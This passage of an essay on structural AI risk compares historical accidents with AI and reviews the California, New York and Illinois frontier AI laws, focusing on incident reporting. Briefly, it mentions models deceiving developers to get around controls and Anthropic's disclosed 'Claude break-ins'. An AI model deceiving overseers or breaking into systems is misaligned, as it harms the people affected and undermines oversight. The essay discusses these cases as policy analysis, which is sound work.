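In *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure*, a 2019 essay for Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argue that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse is incomplete because it focuses on the last step before the harm. Calling a harm an accident leads people to look for a technical fault, and calling it misuse leads them to look for a bad person. Neither label prompts them to ask why so many people had reason to take risks.

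One of their examples is the railways of 1914. According to a well-known interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but they changed which choices were rational for each government.

Another is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors had detected her in time to brake. Engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they worried it would make the ride jerky, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Kroll and colleagues add that prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over. The researchers call someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes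 the blame for a system they had little control over.

The structural view fits much of the historical record, including the escalation over Ukraine before MH17 and the commercial pressure behind the 737 MAX. It also helps reconcile two accounts of Chernobyl. Hendrycks and colleagues use the accident to show that disasters happen even without competition, while Kroll and colleagues blame a rush to build reactors and keep factories supplied with electricity. Both can be right, because organisations can rush even when they have no rivals.

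The structural worry about AI is that each company may think it has to release models quickly because the others will. Common rules might reduce that pressure, but better engineering inside one company would do little about it. A structural explanation also has limits, because almost any accident has a structural cause if investigators go back far enough, and blaming competition does not help an engineer decide what to fix. Structural analysis works best as an addition to the study of accidents, since someone still has to find the immediate cause of each one.

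### Whether state laws could supply the missing lessons

*We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, partly credits aviation's safety record to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates American air accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Arnold and Toner proposed a similar system for AI in 2021, with a shared database of accidents and near misses and protection for companies' commercial secrets.

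Three American states have since passed laws that go some way towards this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties:

| State | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
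| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is small for companies of this size, so the law's effect will depend more on how much they care about their reputations than on the fine.

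How much can be learned from the reports these laws require depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53, as California enacted it in 2025, mostly requires reports when someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has become real. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic publicly disclosed the Claude break-ins even though the law probably did not require it to report them, since they injured nobody and the company found no attempt at concealment.

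That is a serious gap, because near misses were the most useful warnings in other industries. Under a similar rule, Babcock & Wilcox would not have had to report the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, where nobody was hurt and the fuel was undamaged. Aviation authorities investigate incidents as well as crashes. The state laws appear to have no equivalent of the NTSB, which can investigate instead of relying on a company's account.

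Illinois's audits could help with the second problem, but the first ones are more than a year away, and several generations of models will have been replaced by then. Auditors will also need access to what a company knows, which the officials who approved the 737 MAX did not have. Kroll and colleagues describe another way checks can fail. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt it badly, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI company that writes its own safety framework could respond to an inconvenient result in the same way.

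AI investigators have a great advantage over their predecessors in that they may be able to rerun an accident under different conditions. Anthropic could replay its models' break-ins with the evidence changed, but nobody could rerun the night at Chernobyl with a different crew or a better rod margin. If the laws gave outside investigators the records and models they needed to do this, people could learn far more from each small AI accident than from a damaged reactor. They would still need small accidents to happen before a catastrophic one.
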